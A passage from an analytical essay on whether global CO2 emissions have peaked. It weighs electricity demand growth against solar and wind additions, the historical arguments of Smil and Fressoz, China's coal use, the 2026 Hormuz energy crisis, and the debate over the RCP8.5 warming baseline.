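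| Growth in demand | Clean output needed in the first year (TWh) | Solar panels that would supply it (GW) | Years in which fossil generation falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 620 | 520 | 25 |
| 3% | 930 | 780 | 3 |
| 4% | 1,240 | 1,030 | 0 |

If electricity demand grew by 3% a year, fossil generation would peak, fall slightly for three years and then start rising again. For a lasting decline, the world would have to add more clean power each year than it did the year before, or demand would have to grow more slowly. This is why it matters so much for emissions if solar installations level off, even at a record level.

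Electricity demand has usually grown by more than clean generation has. It did so between 2010 and 2023, even though world solar capacity grew 40-fold and wind capacity sixfold. Evans and Viisainen report that coal-fired generation rose by 23% over the period and gas-fired generation by 36%.

Renewable output will probably grow by less than electricity demand again in 2026. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow by 3.6%, or about 1,150 TWh including losses in power lines. The agency expects output from renewables, which supplied a third of the world's electricity in 2025, to grow by just over 8%, or at least 850 TWh. That leaves up to 300 TWh for other sources. Nuclear output is growing slowly and gas-fired output is flat, so most of the remainder must come from coal. The agency therefore expects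 CO2 emissions from electricity to rise by 1% in 2026, then level off in 2027.

The agency could underestimate both solar power and coal because it underestimated electricity demand. In its 2024 outlook, which many people read as good news about solar, it raised its projection of solar output in 2030 by 1,000 TWh. But it raised projected demand by 1,700 TWh, so its projection for coal-fired power also rose, by nearly 900 TWh.

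Projections for energy as a whole have the same weak point. In the 2024 outlook, clean energy grows by 48 exajoules (EJ) by 2030 and total demand grows by only 34 EJ (5%, or about 0.7% a year), so fossil fuel use falls by 14 EJ. If demand grew by 1% a year instead, it would rise by about 49 EJ and fossil fuel use would not fall. World energy demand grew by about 2% in 2024.

The agency tested its projection against slower sales of electric cars, more data centres and more heatwaves. It found that all of these combined would delay the peaks by no more than a few years. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), a comparison of major outlooks by the American research institute Resources for the Future, finds that coal-fired power falls by 2050 in every scenario, by between 21% and 100%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters make similar assumptions about total demand.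 Demand grows by well below 1% a year in every scenario except the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, so one mistake about it would affect nearly all of the scenarios.

There is good reason to expect total energy demand to grow more slowly, because electric cars waste much less energy than petrol cars. Each unit of electricity can replace about three units of oil. But the saving comes only as people replace their cars and boilers, which takes decades.

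### Smil and Fressoz on past transitions

Vaclav Smil, a Czech-Canadian energy scholar, bases his pessimism on how long earlier transitions took, counting from when a fuel reached 5% of the world's energy supply. Coal reached that share around 1840 and took 60 years to reach half. Over the same length of time, oil rose from 5% around 1915 to about 40%, and natural gas rose from 5% around 1930 to only about a quarter. By this standard the solar transition has barely begun, because solar panels supply less than 2% of final energy.

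Three transitions are a small sample, and nobody was trying to speed them up. Companies and households adopted coal and oil because they were cheaper or more convenient, and governments didn't penalise the older fuels. Solar panels are also much quicker to build than mines, railways and refineries. But slow transitions also start with fast growth from a small share, and the S-curve forecasts differ so widely because forecasters can't distinguish fast transitions from slow ones using early data.

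Smil's second argument draws on the period since 1997, when governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions. In *Halfway Between Kyoto and 2050* (2024), he calculates that fossil fuels' share of the world's energy fell from 86% in 1997 to 82% in 2022, while the amount of fossil fuel burned rose by 55%.

These figures imply that total energy use rose by about 63% and that clean energy roughly doubled, covering a quarter of the growth in demand. The Energy Transitions Commission estimates that this share had risen to about 40% in 2025, while the Global Carbon Budget scientists put it at two thirds. The three figures measure somewhat different things, but they suggest that the average since 1997 understates the current pace. If demand keeps growing at today's rate, solar, wind and electric cars would have to expand by 50% more each year than they do now to offset all of the growth.

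Smil also argues that modern life depends on four materials that are hard to make without fossil fuels: steel, cement, plastics and ammonia, the basis of most fertiliser. In *How the World Really Works* (2022), he estimates that producing them causes about a quarter of CO2 emissions from fossil fuels. Clean electricity alone would not eliminate these emissions, because most steelmakers use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore as well as to heat it, and limestone gives off CO2 when heated to make cement, whatever the heat source. Hydrogen could replace coal in steelmaking, but few of the planned projects have gone ahead.

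This is a strong argument against expecting emissions to reach zero soon, but a weaker one against a peak, because the other three quarters of emissions can fall first. Emissions from these materials can also fall when demand for them drops. China's cement output has fallen by more than a quarter since 2014 as construction slowed, though India and Africa still have much of their building ahead of them.

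The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues, more radically, in *More and More and More* (2024) that the world has never gone through an energy transition. The use of wood, coal and oil all grew in absolute terms, even though charts of energy shares seem to show coal replacing wood and oil replacing coal. New sources even increased the use of old ones. In the early twentieth century, Britain used more timber to prop up its coal mines than it had burned as firewood in the 1750s. The oil industry needed steel for pipelines, tankers and cars, and steelmakers needed coal.

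Manufacturing clean energy equipment can also add to demand for coal. The IEA attributed much of the extra electricity demand in its 2024 outlook to factories, notably in China, including those that make solar panels and batteries. That demand helped to raise its projection for coal. Fressoz is right that counting only the panels misses this effect.

However, a wind farm that replaces coal power makes up for the emissions from its steel in about a month. It needs roughly 120 tonnes of steel per MW, and making that steel in a blast furnace emits about 240 tonnes of CO2. Each MW produces about 3,100 MWh a year, which avoids about 2,800 tonnes of CO2, since coal power emits around 0.9 tonnes per MWh. Fressoz's point is that wind power avoids no emissions if it only adds to the electricity supply.

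Fressoz's history shows that new energy sources do not automatically displace old ones, but not that they can't. The older sources kept growing because total demand grew by more than the new sources supplied, and that can change. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, and Corinne Le Quéré, a Global Carbon Budget scientist, says that countries on every continent are cutting emissions while their economies grow. Fressoz can reply that wealthy countries import goods made with coal elsewhere. The strongest test is therefore whether emissions fall in China, where many of those goods are made.

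### China's coal and oil

China produces 32% of the world's fossil CO2 emissions, or about 12 billion tonnes a year. The Global Carbon Budget projects that China's emissions will fall by 0.9% in 2026, after two years of slow growth. It also estimates that China accounts for half of the emissions that renewables and electric cars avoid worldwide.

Emissions from oil fall by 4.6%, while those from coal rise by 0.3%, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Some of the drop in oil emissions should last, since more than half of new cars in China are electric, but some is a response to expensive oil and could reverse.

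These numbers partly support Hannah Ritchie's argument that China can build coal plants without burning more coal. China's electricity demand is set to grow by 5.5% in 2026, so coal emissions would have risen much faster if coal plants had kept their old share of generation. Coal use has roughly levelled off but has not yet begun the decline that optimists expect.

Coal use will be harder to reduce if solar installations keep falling. China used about 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, so growth of 5.5% would add about 570 TWh. If each kW of panels produces 1.2 MWh a year, the 382 GW China installed in 2025 produce about 460 TWh a year. The roughly 290 GW that SolarPower Europe forecasts for 2026 would produce about 350 TWh. Wind, nuclear and hydropower would then have to supply about 220 TWh more before coal use could fall, twice as much as if China installed as many panels as in 2025.

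Rising emissions in India could offset the fall in China's. The Global Carbon Budget scientists project that Indian emissions will rise by 4.4% in 2026, faster than the ten-year average of 3.5%. Although India emits only about a quarter as much as China, its projected increase is slightly larger in tonnes than China's decrease.

### The Hormuz crisis and the possible peak of 2025

Evans reports that the IEA concluded in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* that CO2 emissions might have peaked in 2025. The agency published the report during what it calls the largest energy shock in history, caused by the war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The crisis temporarily cut the world's supply of liquefied natural gas by nearly 20% and made oil scarce and expensive.

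Fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, from the 38.4 billion tonnes that Enerdata gives for 2025, mainly because emissions from oil are projected to fall by 1.9%. Oil causes about a third of fossil emissions, so this takes about 0.6% off the total. Emissions from gas are projected to fall by 0.3% and those from coal to rise by 0.6%. If oil emissions stayed level, fossil emissions would rise by about 0.2%.

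That sum somewhat exaggerates how much the crisis reduced emissions. Electric cars would have displaced some oil anyway, and expensive gas led power companies in several Asian and European countries to burn more coal. But it shows that a small change can determine whether emissions rise or fall. Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate research centre CICERO says, "A drop in emissions in one year is not a peak". Emissions also fell during the financial crisis in 2009 and the pandemic in 2020, but both times they exceeded their earlier level within about two years.

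Whether emissions peaked in 2025 also depends on whether one counts deforestation and other changes in land use, which add several billion tonnes of CO2 a year. Fossil emissions fall in 2026, largely because of the war, but total emissions including land use reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025. Carbon Brief attributes the increase mainly to peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia, in a year with a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to the region. If land-use emissions had stayed at their 2025 level, the total would have fallen to 42.6 billion tonnes, so the record is largely due to the weather.

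The measurements are also less precise than the announcements suggest. The 2026 edition of the Global Carbon Budget raised its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, more than the projected fall, because concrete appears to reabsorb less CO2 than previously assumed. A revision like this shifts the whole series and may not change the year of the peak, but a one-year decline of 0.4% is too small to identify a peak with confidence.

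The crisis could still have a lasting effect. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, told Evans that it is "turbocharging" electrification, and electricity prices give some support to this view. In the second quarter of 2026, average wholesale prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher than a year earlier. In Australia, where renewables and batteries had expanded quickly, they were about 45% lower.

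But wholesale prices hardly changed in the United States, which has its own gas, and rose by less than 10% in India, which relies mainly on coal. The crisis therefore gives countries a reason to use domestic energy of any kind, which could mean more coal in countries that mine it.

The agency said in 2022 that the war in Ukraine had "turbo-charged" the shift away from fossil fuels, but coal use then rose to new records. Governments have so far been less enthusiastic than Birol. At the COP31 climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, they failed to adopt a goal of getting 35% of final energy from electricity by 2035. Electricity's share was 20% in 2023, and in its 2024 outlook the agency expected it to reach only 32% by 2050 under stated policies.

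### How much warming forecasters expect

The world would keep warming after emissions peaked. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, and the world has already warmed by about 1.4°C. If total emissions stayed at 43 billion tonnes a year until 2100, they would add about 3.2 trillion tonnes and bring warming to roughly 2.8°C. If emissions instead fell steadily to half that level by 2100, warming would be about 2.5°C. These calculations leave out methane and other gases, but they show that the speed of the decline matters far more than whether emissions peak in 2025 or 2028.

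Energy emissions fall slowly in the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario from 2025. The agency's *Stepping up the pace of change?* shows them falling from just over 38 billion tonnes to 35 billion by the mid-2030s and below 30 billion by 2050. The decline to the mid-2030s is less than 1% a year, and most of it comes from Chinese power plants burning less coal.

| Estimate | Policies counted | Warming by 2100 |
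|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2015 | Current policies | 3.5°C |
| IEA, 2018 | Current policies plus pledges and plans | 2.7°C |
| IEA, 2024 | Stated policies | 2.4°C |
| IEA, 2025 | Stated policies | 2.5°C |
| IEA, 2025 | Current policies | 2.9°C |
| IEA, 2026 | Present course | at least 2.4°C |
| Energy Transitions Commission, 2026 | Present course | about 2.5°C |

Optimists often compare the 3.5°C of warming expected before the Paris Agreement with the 2.4 or 2.5°C expected today. Evans and Viisainen make this comparison, but the older figure in their chart comes from a scenario that counted only current policies. The 2025 figure from the same kind of scenario is 2.9°C. On that basis, expected warming has fallen by about 0.6°C in ten years, not by a full degree.

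Most of the improvement also came early. Warming estimates that include planned policies have fallen by only 0.2 or 0.3°C since 2018, during the largest solar boom in history, and not at all since 2023. Higher demand and more coal use have offset the gains from cheaper solar panels and batteries.

The climate's response to CO2 adds uncertainty. The IPCC considers it likely that doubling the CO2 in the air would eventually warm the world by 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. If warming by 2100 scales in proportion to this response, a central estimate of 2.5°C becomes a range of about 2.1 to 3.3°C. That range is wider than the gap between the IEA's current-policies and stated-policies estimates.

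### The dispute over the high-emissions baseline

Many people remember warnings from the early 2010s of 4 or 5°C of warming. Most of these were based on RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that climate scientists used for the IPCC's report of 2013 and 2014. In this pathway, CO2 emissions exceed 100 billion tonnes a year by 2100, and the central estimate of warming is about 4.3°C. Scientists and journalists often described it as "business as usual".

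Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to that label in *Nature* in 2020. They pointed out that RCP8.5 requires a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. The pathway's designers had meant it as a high-end case among futures without climate policy, not as the most likely one.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total. But emissions pathways, like S-curves, are close together in their early years and separate later, so a good match over 15 years is poor evidence about emissions in 2100, which in RCP8.5 depend on a huge expansion of coal use.

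The pathway looked less far-fetched when modellers designed it. In the 2000s, world coal use grew by about 4% a year, fast enough to increase fivefold in about 40 years. Growth slowed sharply after 2013, as China's industrial boom weakened. Solar panels supplied only about 1% of the world's electricity in the mid-2010s, so they cannot have been the main cause of the slowdown. Some of the improvement since the early 2010s is therefore real but not a result of cheap clean energy.

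According to Carbon Brief, growth in total CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7% a year between 2006 and 2015 to 0.3% a year between 2016 and 2025. At the earlier rate, emissions would have reached about 49 billion tonnes in 2025 instead of 42.8 billion. Lower emissions from land use account for part of the difference.

On these estimates, the fall in expected warming from 4.3°C to 2.5°C has three parts. About 0.8°C of the 1.8°C fall comes from starting with RCP8.5 instead of the IEA's 2015 estimate of 3.5°C, so it does not reflect progress. Another 0.4°C depends on policies that governments have planned but not yet put into force. The remaining 0.6°C, a third of the total, reflects policies in force, cheaper technology and slower growth in coal. These shares are approximate because the estimates come from different models.

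Climate modellers have since designed new scenarios for the next round of IPCC reports, with a lower top end, partly because the old top scenario, RCP8.5, had come to look implausible. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that emissions are already above all of the new main baselines, including "High". This is awkward for the modellers, but it does not make RCP8.5 plausible again. A bad fire season and the upward revision of past emissions could explain some of the gap, and the "High" scenario, like RCP8.5, differs from the others mainly after 2030.
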